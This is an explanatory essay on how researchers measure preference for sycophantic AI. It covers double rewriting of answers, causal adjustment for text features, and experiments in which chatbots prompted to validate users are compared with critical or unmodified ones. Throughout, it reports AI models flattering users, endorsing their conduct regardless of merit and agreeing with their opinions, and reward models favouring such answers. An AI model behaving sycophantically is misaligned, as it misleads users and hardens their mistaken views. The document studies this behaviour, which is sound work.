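To see how much a rewrite's unintended changes matter, the researchers tested whether beginning a film review with a vowel affects its score from a reward model. It should make almost no difference. They then added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, when the real cause is the spelling.

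Rewriting the text a second time fixes this. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling and differ in their first letter, so comparing them gives an effect of 0. The original serves only as the starting point for the rewrites.

The same arithmetic applies to flattery. In this invented example, a plain answer scores 60, flattery itself adds 2 points, and any rewriting adds 5 by polishing the prose.

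| Version | Flattery | Polish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plain answer | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Flattering rewrite | +2 | +5 | 67 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite, plain again | 0 | +5 | 65 |

A single rewrite estimates the effect at 67 − 60, or 7 points, more than three times the true effect, while the double rewrite estimates it at 67 − 65, or 2 points.

If the original is flattering instead, it scores 62 and its plain rewrite scores 65. With a single rewrite, flattery then appears to lower the score by 3 points. In a dataset with equal numbers of flattering and plain originals, these two errors would cancel and give the correct average of 2 points, but only if rewriting improved both kinds of original equally. It did not in the film reviews, because only those beginning with a vowel had typos to correct.

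### The assumptions behind the cancellation

To show when double rewriting works, Reber and colleagues divide the reward into two parts:

reward = a(trait, fixed content) + b(other features that rewriting may change)

For a plain original, the two rewrites have these rewards:

flattering rewrite = a(flattering, content) + b(changes made in the first rewrite)

plain rewrite = a(plain, content) + b(changes made in the second rewrite)

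If both rewrites tend to make the same kinds of unwanted change, the two b terms are equal on average over many answers. Subtracting the second line from the first then leaves a(flattering, content) − a(plain, content), which is the effect of flattery. The estimate from any single pair can still be wrong.

The argument needs two assumptions. One is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose GPT-4o adds useful detail worth 3 points whenever it makes an answer more flattering, and removes that detail when it makes the answer plain again. The flattering rewrite now scores 70 and the plain one still scores 65, so the estimate is 5 points instead of 2. This error seems likely with flattery, since adding praise usually lengthens an answer and removing it shortens the answer.

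The other assumption is that the two parts can be added together. If flattery added 2 points to a score in clumsy prose but 6 in polished prose, the double rewrite would give 6, which is right for polished answers but too high for the clumsy originals.

Some texts also have no sensible opposite version. When the researchers asked for negative and positive versions of a neutral question about folding clothes, the final rewrite contained the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Sycophancy has the same problem, because a user who asks for the boiling point of water has expressed no view for the answer to agree with.

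Double rewriting did well in the test with typos. Its estimate stayed close to zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimates from unedited reviews and from single rewrites moved further away. When they applied the method to several leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than they got by simply comparing long answers with short ones. They concluded that the supposed bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This finding is about reward models and doesn't show how much people like long answers.

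### Checking the edits

More recent methods try to prevent unwanted changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which also studies reward models, first has a language model quote the passages in which a behaviour appears. A second step edits the text around those passages and leaves the rest alone as far as possible. The editor is instructed to preserve even errors such as typos. *VoirDire* (2026) edits texts to study language models that act as judges, and accepts an edited pair only if it meets conditions such as limits on length and on the number of changed words.

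Such checks are useful but can miss important changes. Adding the word "not" reverses a claim while changing almost nothing else in the text. If length is strictly limited, an editor who adds a sentence of praise has to cut something else. The researcher must decide whether the extra words are part of the treatment. The edited text must also read naturally, since judges may dislike awkward prose regardless of its attitude to the user. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) grades texts for naturalness on a scale from severely degraded to perfectly natural.

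*Compared to What?* (2026) makes a more basic criticism of experiments in which researchers change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and record how a language model's output changes. Each wording of that detail is a hidden version of the treatment, so the effect of "gender" is ill-defined until the researcher specifies the wording or averages over several. The paper recommends checking whether the effect is larger than that of a harmless rewording.

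The same criticism applies to rewritten answers. An experiment with one flattering version per question can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of that particular phrasing. A better experiment would include several flattering versions of each answer, as well as pairs in which neither answer is flattering but the wording differs, to show how much ratings vary when flattery stays the same. Double rewriting partly addresses the problem because both versions in each comparison have been through the rewriter.

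### What people chose between rewritten answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested rewritten answers on both people and automated judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to produce pairs that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. For the sycophancy pairs, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

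Most human raters preferred the sycophantic version in about 50% of pairs, while three commercial language models used as judges chose it in about 75–85%. A developer who used those models in place of people would overestimate how often people preferred these sycophantic answers.

The four reward models in the study favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, or slightly less. But they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Choosing at random would produce 50% disagreement, so the models did not predict well which sycophantic answers people would prefer.

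The human figure of 50% is only weak evidence that people were indifferent. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, which is consistent with a modest preference in either direction. The study's formula also counts ties against the sycophantic version, because a pair favours that version only if a majority chose it. If there were many ties, people may have picked the sycophantic answer more often than the plain one.

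In the example that the paper prints, the edit changed more than sycophancy. The plain answer to a question about exercise has nine words and mentions research. The sycophantic version has 24 words, calls the question insightful and omits the research. A judge could reject it for being wordy or lacking evidence, which would hide any preference for the praise.

The judges also had no stake in the opinions, as in the earlier experiment by Sharma and colleagues on misconceptions. They read a question that someone else had supposedly asked and saw that person being flattered. People may enjoy being flattered themselves even if they find it ridiculous when a stranger is flattered. To test that, an experimenter would have to ask participants for their own opinions before showing them rewritten replies.

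Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared these results with the human votes in a dataset used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers in that dataset had jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon had a less favourable relationship with human choices in the rewritten pairs. This may be because the dataset's answers with jargon were better in other ways. The researchers suggest another explanation, that jargon is easier to notice when little else differs. For sycophancy, the relationship was much the same in both sets of votes.

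### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Rewriting requires new ratings for every edited answer. Researchers can instead leave the texts as they are, assign them to readers at random, and adjust statistically for the other ways they differ. Fong and Grimmer recommend measuring the texts' other features, for example by sorting texts into topics, and adjusting for those that the trait doesn't cause, though it is often hard to tell which those are.

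Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way to adjust for features that nobody has listed. It works in four steps:

1. An open language model writes each text, or repeats an existing text word for word. The researcher records the model's internal representation of the text, which is a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in their main example).
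2. People read randomly assigned texts and rate them.
3. A neural network condenses each list of numbers into a shorter summary that helps to predict the ratings. This summary, which they call a deconfounder, is meant to capture everything except the trait that affects the ratings.
4. The researcher compares the ratings of texts that have similar summaries but differ in the trait.

If f is the summary of a text, μ₁(f) is the expected rating of texts with that summary and the trait, and μ₀(f) is the expected rating of those without it, then:

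effect = average over all texts of [μ₁(f) − μ₀(f)]

The full method adds a correction based on each text's propensity score, which is the probability that a text with that summary has the trait.

In an earlier experiment by Fong and Grimmer, people read biographies of politicians and rated them from 0 to 100. When the method was applied to these ratings, it estimated that military experience raised them by 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods, which used a different language model to represent the texts, gave −4.3 and +45.7 on the same data. An increase of 45.7 points for military experience is hardly believable, and the spread of estimates shows that the result can depend heavily on the method of adjustment.

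The older methods probably failed because of a lack of overlap. Overlap means that, for any combination of the other features, a text may have the trait or lack it:

0 < P(trait | other features) < 1

If every flattering answer in a dataset were detailed and every plain answer were brief, the two groups would not overlap in detail, and no regression could separate the effect of flattery from that of detail without untested assumptions. Adjusting for too much of the text creates the same problem. A text's full internal representation determines every word, so it also determines whether the text has the trait. Given that representation, the probability that the text has the trait is always 0 or 1, and no two texts with the same representation differ in the trait.

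The older methods train their summary to predict the trait as well as the ratings. In the biography data, these methods put the probability of military experience below 1% or above 99% for all 5,291 ratings. Imai and Nakamura avoid this by fitting the summary to the ratings alone.

### Whether sycophancy can vary on its own

The method assumes that the trait can be changed while everything else that affects the rating stays the same, which Imai and Nakamura call separability. In their toy examples, "He is a doctor" can become "She is a doctor" without changing the profession, but "Mrs. Park loves her children" can't become a sentence about Mr. Park unless the pronoun changes too. If readers respond to both titles and pronouns, their ratings can't show the effect of the title alone. In simulations where the trait and the confounder overlapped heavily, every method tested performed badly, including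 the new one.

Rewriting depends on the same condition, because an editor can't produce a version that can't exist. Only some forms of sycophancy meet it.

Praise comes closest to being an attribute that an editor can change without changing any others. The editor can add "What a thoughtful question" to the start of an answer and leave the rest alone. This makes the answer four words longer, but adding a neutral opening of the same length to the other version would keep the two equal in length.

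If accuracy counts as a separate feature, researchers cannot change whether an answer agrees with a user's factual claim without also changing its accuracy. For example, if a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, any answer that agrees is wrong. Researchers can still measure the combined effect of agreeing and being wrong, which may be what matters to a developer. They can also study only how the correction is phrased, for example by comparing a blunt correction with one that says the mistake is common.

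Agreement with a user's opinion is an intermediate case. Replies for and against a policy can have the same length and tone, but they have to give different reasons, and one set of reasons may be better. Experimenters can correct for this by showing both replies to people on both sides. Suppose that supporters of the policy rate the favourable reply at 70 and the unfavourable one at 60, while opponents rate the unfavourable reply at 64 and the favourable one at 62. Agreement appears to raise ratings by 10 points among supporters and 2 among opponents. If the favourable reply is better argued, and this raises its rating equally in both groups, the advantage increases the first figure and reduces the second by the same amount. Averaging the two figures cancels it, which leaves 6 points as the effect of agreement. The method fails if each side thinks its own reasons are better, although that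 could also be seen as part of why people like agreement.

Imai and Nakamura suggest a direct check on separability that combines the two approaches. The researcher has a person or a language model change only the trait in the original texts, then collects new ratings and repeats the analysis. If the trait can vary alone, the new estimate should be close to the original one.

Their basic method also assumes that the text alone determines whether the trait is present. That is doubtful for sycophancy, since one reader may take a compliment as sincere and another as flattery. They offer an extension that estimates the effect of noticing a trait, among people who notice it only when it is there. The extension assumes that the trait affects people only through their noticing it, but the researchers acknowledge that readers may respond to a feature without being aware of it. If flattery works this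 way, as it could well do, the extension's estimate would be wrong.

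## Sycophantic advisers compared with critical ones

Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues received advice themselves or imagined that they did, whereas the judges in most rewriting experiments read advice meant for someone else. The advice concerned personal conflicts, in which a chatbot could side with the user or tell them they had behaved badly. The researchers' 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The final version, which *Science* published in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. The researchers preregistered all three, meaning they recorded their planned analyses in advance.

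### Four disputes and sixteen replies

The first two experiments used four written disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users decide who was in the wrong. In one, news of a couple's pregnancy comes out at a family Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. The forum blamed the poster in all four disputes, but GPT-4o had told each poster that they were not in the wrong. GPT-4o's answers count as sycophantic because they contradict the forum's independent judgement.

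The sycophantic replies were GPT-4o's own answers. To make the critical replies, GPT-4o rewrote those answers to reach the opposite verdict, using Reddit commenters' arguments but keeping the original style. It then wrote a second version of each reply in the voice of a close friend, which made four replies to each of four disputes. Each participant read one of the 16 replies.

Participants imagined being the poster, read the reply, wrote down their impressions and drafted a message to the other person in the dispute. They then rated the quality of the reply and how likely they were to use the AI again for similar questions, each on a single scale from 1 to 7. A standard questionnaire, scored from 0 to 7, measured performance trust (whether the AI seems capable and dependable) and moral trust (whether it seems truthful, considerate and honest in its intentions).

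### Eight rounds about a real conflict

In the third experiment, participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and kept those who had experienced something "very similar" to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. After an attention check, 800 remained. Each had an eight-round conversation with one of two versions of GPT-4o, then answered the same questions as in the written experiments.

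The two system prompts were nearly identical. Both told the model to be polite, respectful and empathic, and not to suggest actions unless the user asked about one. But one told it to view the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other told it to take the opposite view.

The conversations still differed in more than the verdict. The critical model's replies mentioned the other person in the conflict more often and were much more likely to include that person's point of view, which appeared in fewer than 10% of the sycophantic model's replies. So users of the critical model received information that users of the sycophantic model mostly did not.

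The researchers also gave the conversation histories to ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic model did, so the critical model was more unusual than the sycophantic one.

### How users rated the two advisers

Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher on every preference measure in all three experiments. The table gives the regression coefficients for sycophancy in scale points, with 95% confidence intervals.

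| Outcome | Written advice, tone varied (804 people) | Written advice, source varied (801 people) | Live conversation (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of return | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Performance trust | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
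| Moral trust | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

Each experiment measured several outcomes, and some could look significant by chance, so Cheng and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one below 0.05 × k/m, where k is its rank and m is the number of tests. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. Every effect in the table remained significant after the correction.

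A difference of 0.61 points is moderate. The width of its interval implies that return ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the effect is about 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic model would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the critical model about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if sycophancy had no effect.

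Coefficients in the preprint imply that users in the live experiment also rated the critical model above the scale's midpoint of 4, on average. Its average ratings were about 5.3 for quality and 4.8 for willingness to return, compared with about 5.8 and 5.4 for the sycophantic model.

In the preprint, adjusting the live results for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI reduces the effect on return from 0.61 to 0.51 and the effect on moral trust from 0.45 to 0.31. In a randomised experiment, such adjustments should usually change little. The drop may be because participants reported their attitudes to AI after the conversation. If an agreeable conversation improved someone's opinion of AI in general, that opinion is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of sycophancy's effect.

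### Crossing agreement with tone

Agreeable replies often sound friendly too, so a simple comparison could confuse the two traits. The first written experiment used a factorial design, in which researchers vary two or more factors independently and test every combination. A quarter of the participants read a sycophantic reply in a warm, human-like tone, a quarter a sycophantic reply in a neutral, machine-like tone, and the rest a critical reply in one of the same two tones. The regression for each outcome was:

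rating = b₀ + b₁S + b₂W + b₃(S × W) + error

S is 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 for a critical one, and W is 1 for a warm tone and 0 for a machine-like one. The last coefficient, b₃, belongs to the interaction term, which is 1 only for replies that are both sycophantic and warm. The four coefficients mean the following:

- b₀ is the average rating of a critical, machine-like reply.
- b₁ is the effect of sycophancy when the tone is machine-like.
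- b₂ is the effect of warmth when the reply is critical.
- b₃ is how much the effect of sycophancy changes when the tone is warm, so that b₁ + b₃ is sycophancy's effect among warm replies.

For return, the estimates were 0.83 for b₁, 0.23 for b₂ and −0.57 for b₃. Compared with a critical, machine-like reply, the likelihood of return was therefore higher by these amounts:

| | Machine-like tone | Warm tone |
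|---|---|---|
| Critical reply | 0 | 0.23 |
| Sycophantic reply | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Effect of sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.26 |

The figure of 0.83 is the effect of sycophancy in machine-like replies only. The experiment had equal numbers of replies in each tone, so the average effect across both tones is 0.83 − 0.57/2, or about 0.54, which matches the difference in the raw means. The other outcomes follow the same pattern.

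| Outcome | Effect in machine-like tone | Interaction | Effect in warm tone | Difference in raw means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.64 | −0.42 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Likelihood of return | 0.83 | −0.57 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Performance trust | 0.47 | −0.38 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Moral trust | 0.61 | −0.63 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

Among warm replies, the estimated benefit of sycophancy is small. A rough 95% interval for its effect on return is −0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero but also overlaps with the lower part of the interval for machine-like replies (0.42 to 1.23). The evidence that tone changes the effect of sycophancy is also weak. The interval for the interaction is −1.14 to about zero for return and −0.90 to 0.05 for quality.

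Interactions are harder to estimate precisely than average effects. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of an interaction is twice as large, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many people. An experiment large enough to show that people prefer sycophantic replies may be too small to show whether the preference depends on tone.

The two versions of the study report different values for the moral trust interaction. The *Science* article gives −0.57 and reports no other significant interaction after correction. The preprint gives −0.63 for moral trust and −0.57 for return, the latter with the same interval that the article gives for moral trust. The raw means fit the preprint better, because 0.61 − 0.63/2 is 0.295, close to the observed difference of 0.29 in moral trust.

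The rewriting may also have changed more than the tone. In the pregnancy dispute, the machine-like critical reply ends by suggesting that such insensitivity may be why the sister-in-law isn't close to the family. The warm version drops this remark and ends with encouragement and a heart. If participants found the warm criticism milder, criticism and approval differed less in the warm tone, and this alone could produce an interaction. Similarly, in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, the gap in perceived uncritical agreement between the high- and low-sycophancy chatbots depended on whether the conversation was personal or moral.

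Warmth raised the likelihood of return by 0.23 for critical replies but lowered it by 0.34 for sycophantic ones, so milder criticism can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps some participants found approval less sincere from a chatbot that talked like a close friend, although the uncertainty is large and the drop could be due to chance.

### The same words from a person or a machine

The second written experiment crossed sycophancy with the stated source of the advice. Cheng and colleagues reused the machine-like replies and told half of the participants that another person had written them. The regression has the same form, except that a variable for the human label replaces the one for warmth.

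Participants who believed a person had written the advice rated its quality 0.64 points higher (95% interval 0.30 to 0.99) and their likelihood of returning 0.67 points higher (0.26 to 1.08). Their moral trust was 1.09 points higher, a larger effect than sycophancy's 0.68. If the researchers coded the variables as in the tone experiment, these are the effects of labelling critical replies as human-written.

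This manipulation is the least confounded by differences in wording of any in the study, because each reply is word for word the same under both labels. But readers may still assume that a human adviser put in more effort or has been through something similar, and either belief could raise a rating.

The experiment also repeats the test of sycophancy with the same machine-like texts. The new estimates, 0.90 for quality and 0.96 for return, are somewhat higher than the first ones, but the intervals overlap heavily. Because the result recurred in new participants, it is unlikely to be due to who happened to take part. It could still depend on the texts, since both experiments used the same replies to the same four disputes.

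### A favourable verdict or a sycophantic adviser

Cheng and colleagues' experiments provide good evidence that people give higher ratings to an adviser that sides with them than to one that tells them they were wrong. Their conclusion that users prefer sycophantic AI is less well supported.

Each participant saw the adviser judge only one conflict, so they could not tell whether it generally agreed too much. A person who hears that they did nothing wrong may reasonably think that the adviser looked at the facts and agreed with them. The researchers cite earlier work in which people considered an algorithm fairer and more trustworthy when its decision favoured them, and their own result could be another case of this. In the preprint, they suggest that preferences may change once people notice the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

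The written experiments could have separated approval from undeserved approval by including disputes in which the forum had sided with the poster. The regression would then be:

rating = c₀ + c₁(reply approves) + c₂(poster was right) + c₃(both) + error

Here c₁ is the effect of undeserved approval, and c₁ + c₃ is the effect of deserved approval. The poster was in the wrong in all four disputes, so the experiments can estimate only c₁. If c₃ were zero, people would reward deserved and undeserved approval equally. If c₃ were large and positive, a developer could keep much of the benefit of approval with a model that approves only when the user deserves it.

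The live experiment deliberately used ambiguous conflicts, in which reasonable arguments could support either side, but the critical model had to treat the user's behaviour as unacceptable whatever the user had done. In many conversations, the supportive model may have been closer to the truth, and some users may have preferred it for that reason. Without an independent judgement of each conflict, the experiment can't show whether users preferred the supportive model because they like undeserved approval or because they dislike undeserved blame.

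Researchers have also discussed in print how much agreement is normal. In July 2026, *Science* printed a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which accepts that the experiments establish a causal link. In a passage quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Meng describes sycophancy as a predictable by-product of how developers use signals from users in training. Cheng and colleagues write in their reply that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. Users may see the same system as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and each role carries different expectations about agreement, so any single human baseline is imperfect.

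People may expect a confidant to give replies that would be too generous from a neutral outsider. Participants may have rated the supportive model higher because they wanted a confidant, or valued the critical model because they wanted a second opinion. The ratings alone don't show which role they had in mind.

### Liking praise and disliking criticism

The difference between the two advisers also combines two effects:

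sycophantic − critical = (sycophantic − neutral) + (neutral − critical)

The difference between a sycophantic adviser's score and a critical one's combines what users gain from approval with what they lose from criticism. In the live experiment, the difference for return was 0.61, with the sycophantic adviser scoring about 5.4 and the critical one about 4.8. The whole difference would be a penalty for criticism if a neutral adviser had also scored about 5.4, or a reward for approval if it had scored about 4.8. A neutral adviser might also have scored higher than both.

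Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as implied approval, which makes such a condition hard to design. The critical reply to the pregnancy dispute also goes beyond a negative verdict and calls the poster's actions "poorly thought out", so a reader could accept the verdict and still dislike how GPT-4o delivered it.

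The two parts have different implications for a developer who wants to know whether making an assistant less sycophantic would drive users away. A large penalty for criticism would be a reason not to replace approval with blunt disapproval, but developers could infer little from it about how users would respond to an assistant that sets out both sides. In the three-way choice described earlier, more than half of the participants picked the sycophantic AI over a neutral one and a challenging one. This suggests that approval has some appeal of its own, at least in a brief conversation.

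### Intending to return

Participants in these experiments rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to use the chatbot again, minutes after it had approved or disapproved of their behaviour. None of them returned to it during the experiments, and nobody knows how often a person who answers 5 comes back, so a rise from 4.8 to 5.4 can't be converted into a number of visits.

The question also leaves out most of what determines whether people return. A real user can ask other chatbots or people, and may have forgotten the conversation by the next conflict. The user may also know by then whether the advice worked. Participants who had talked to the sycophantic model were less willing to apologise or make amends. If a friendship suffered as a result, the user might think less of the model, or might blame the friend and go back for more support. Only a study of repeated use can show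 which is more common.

Still, the intention to return indicates how people felt when the conversation ended. Developers who train models on ratings collected then would be rewarding approval, whether or not it brings users back.

### Political conversations

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint covering three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes how each one worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o in one of four versions:

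- a sycophantic chatbot, with instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view of gun control;
- a disagreeable chatbot, with instructions to question that view and open the participant up to other perspectives;
- GPT-4o without special instructions, also discussing gun control;
- a control chatbot that talked about owning cats and dogs.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Participants in both experiments rated their attitudes and certainty before and after the conversation.

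People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to interact with them. The sycophantic chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones made them less so. The preference isn't specific to one subject or to GPT-4o, since the second experiment used new topics and a newer model.

The conversation about pets is a useful control for attitudes because it shows how much people's answers change when they talk to a chatbot without discussing the political issue. It is a poor control for enjoyment because people may enjoy discussing pets more than abortion, whatever the chatbot's attitude, so the subject alone could explain a difference in enjoyment between the pet chatbot and a political one. Enjoyment can be compared fairly only between chatbots discussing the same topic.

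Like the study of personal conflicts, the study of political discussions mainly compared agreement with opposition, so its result combines the appeal of validation with the annoyance of being challenged. But the disagreeable chatbot questioned an opinion rather than condemning something participants had done, as the critical adviser did in the personal conflicts study, so the preference for agreement doesn't depend on moral blame.

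Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who thinks a chatbot is neutral does not believe they are choosing flattery, and may prefer it because they think it is more accurate. Cheng and colleagues found no such contrast between their two advisers. In written impressions of the live conversation, 7% of participants who had used the sycophantic model described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical model, which was not a significant difference. Few people mentioned objectivity or bias without being asked, so this measure could easily miss a real difference.

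### Separating facts from validation

A chatbot that agrees with a political opinion usually tells the user that the opinion is sensible and supplies facts in favour of it. Prompts that ask for more sycophancy tend to increase both. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a more sycophantic prompt raised the share of considerations supporting the user's leaning from 62.0% to 77.3%. The ordinary model brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, but the more sycophantic one had no significant effect of that kind.

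In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues varied the two components separately. They divided the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. They used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, so that the results would not rest on a single model. The four main conditions form another factorial design:

outcome = d₀ + d₁V + d₂F + d₃(V × F) + error

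V is 1 if the chatbot validates the user and 0 if it disagrees. F is 1 if the chatbot supplies facts and 0 if it doesn't. The facts support the chatbot's position, so they are evidence for the user's opinion when V is 1 and against it when V is 0.

Enjoyment followed validation, while attitude extremity followed the one-sided facts. These two results correspond to different coefficients, as a made-up example shows.

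| Invented averages | Enjoyment, 0–100 | Change in extremity |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees, no facts | 50 | 0 |
| Disagrees, with facts | 50 | −3 |
| Validates, no facts | 65 | 0 |
| Validates, with facts | 65 | +3 |

For enjoyment, d₁ is 15 and the other two effects are zero, so users enjoy validation equally with or without facts. For extremity, d₁ is zero because agreement without facts has no effect on it. Facts make attitudes 3 points less extreme when the chatbot disagrees, so d₂ is −3. They make attitudes 3 points more extreme when it agrees, so d₃, the difference between the two effects, is 6. These effects average to zero, so an analyst who looked only at the average effect of facts on extremity would miss that facts cause every change in it.

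The third experiment suggests that the component of a sycophantic chatbot that mainly produced enjoyment was not the one that mainly changed attitudes, though the actual results may not separate the two so cleanly. People may therefore like such a chatbot for reasons other than feeling more certain of their opinions. This makes belief change a poor substitute for a measure of preference, even when the same chatbot affects both.

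Removing facts from a chatbot's answers may also change other traits. The answers are likely to be shorter and less informative, and disagreement without reasons may seem rude. Some of the effect attributed to validation could then come from participants disliking a chatbot that contradicted them without offering evidence.

The design also didn't include a chatbot that validated the user while presenting balanced or opposing evidence, because the facts each chatbot presented always supported its side. Developers might want to use this combination. For example, a chatbot could acknowledge why someone worries about immigration, then give the best evidence against their view. If enjoyment depends on validation alone, people should like this chatbot about as much as the fully sycophantic version. But they may feel validated only when the facts support them, in which case they would enjoy it less.

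## Choosing the comparison condition and checking the manipulation

Ordinary chatbots already agree with their users a good deal, so an experiment on whether people like sycophancy needs a carefully chosen comparison. The experiments on personal conflicts compared it with an adviser that took the other side. The earlier political experiments also included an unmodified chatbot. Hedrih reports that the third left it out, so that experiment can't show whether people enjoy pure validation more than a chatbot's usual answers. Naveed and Fain included both an unmodified model and a less agreeable one, and whether people seemed to like sycophancy depended on which of the two it was compared with.

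### Four versions of one model

All four versions in the study ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Naveed and Fain instructed the objective version to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. They instructed the soft-sycophantic version to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic version never to say that the user was wrong. The unmodified version had no persona instructions.

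In one experiment, 200 people discussed three proposals with their assigned version: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, they rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the model had treated their view respectfully, that they trusted its information and reasoning, and that they were satisfied with the conversation. In the other experiment, 198 different people each used one version to get feedback on two emails. That experiment measured how people revised their emails and how good the revised emails were, so the evidence on preference comes from the first experiment.

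Naveed and Fain also ran each version through published benchmarks to check that the prompts had worked. The first four rows of the table come from ELEPHANT, a set of tests for social forms of sycophancy. The fifth comes from a test in which a simulated user keeps pushing for a wrong answer. The last two rows show the participants' ratings, adjusted for the topic and for their initial opinion, confidence and topic familiarity.

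| | Objective | Unmodified | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Avoids being direct | 54% | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Clears both sides of the same dispute | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Correct after repeated pushback | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
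| Respect, compared with objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |

The objective version scored significantly lower than every other version on satisfaction and respect. Participants also trusted it 0.52 points less than the unmodified version. The unmodified version did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version on any of the three ratings.

### One set of ratings and two controls

All the satisfaction figures come from one regression, so subtracting one from another gives the remaining comparisons:

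hard-sycophantic − objective = +0.52

hard-sycophantic − unmodified = 0.52 − 0.64 = −0.12

With the objective version as the control, sycophancy raises satisfaction by half a point on a five-point scale. With the unmodified version as the control, the estimated effect is slightly negative and could easily be zero. A researcher who tested the same sycophantic chatbot against only one control could therefore have reported that users prefer sycophancy or that they are indifferent to it, depending on which control they chose.

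The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer considering whether to make an ordinary assistant more flattering should compare the flattering version with the unmodified one. Users showed no sign of being more satisfied with the flattering version. If the developer is instead considering making the assistant less agreeable, the relevant comparison is between the unmodified and objective versions, which suggests that satisfaction would fall if the change used a prompt like the one for the objective version.

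Neither control is free of sycophancy. The unmodified version is a poor neutral baseline because it validated users in 78% of its benchmark replies. It can also differ between studies, because developers can retrain their models and models from different companies agree with users to different degrees. The objective version was close to neutral on one test, in which the user states a view and the model picks one of two answers. It matched the user's view 54.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no lean towards the user on average. Validation has no equivalent neutral figure, because some users are right and should be told so.

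The objective version also differs from the unmodified one in ways that have little to do with sycophancy. Naveed and Fain told it to be brief, skip unnecessary praise, admit uncertainty and point out flaws without being asked. Any of these instructions could lower satisfaction. Respect fell further than satisfaction or trust, which could mean that people minded how the model disagreed more than the disagreement itself. But Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary agreement and tone separately, as the factorial experiment on personal conflicts did. A long prompt about something irrelevant might also change a model's answers a little, and a fifth version with such a prompt would have shown by how much.

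Satisfaction rises with the first increase in validation but not with the second. The unmodified version has 28 percentage points more validation than the objective version and scores 0.64 points higher on satisfaction. At that rate, the further 16 percentage points in the hard-sycophantic version should add about 0.36 points, but the estimated change is −0.12. Users may want only a certain amount of validation. Alternatively, the objective version may have lost points for its brevity and unrequested criticism, in which case validation matters less than the first comparison suggests.

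The scale may be another reason. Mean satisfaction with the unmodified version was 4.41 out of 5, so many participants must already have given it the top rating and could not have rated another version higher. A choice between versions would not have this ceiling, which may help explain why the sycophantic AI did better in the three-way choice described earlier. A chatbot prompted to be neutral may also be less agreeable than an unmodified one.

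### When a non-significant difference means no difference

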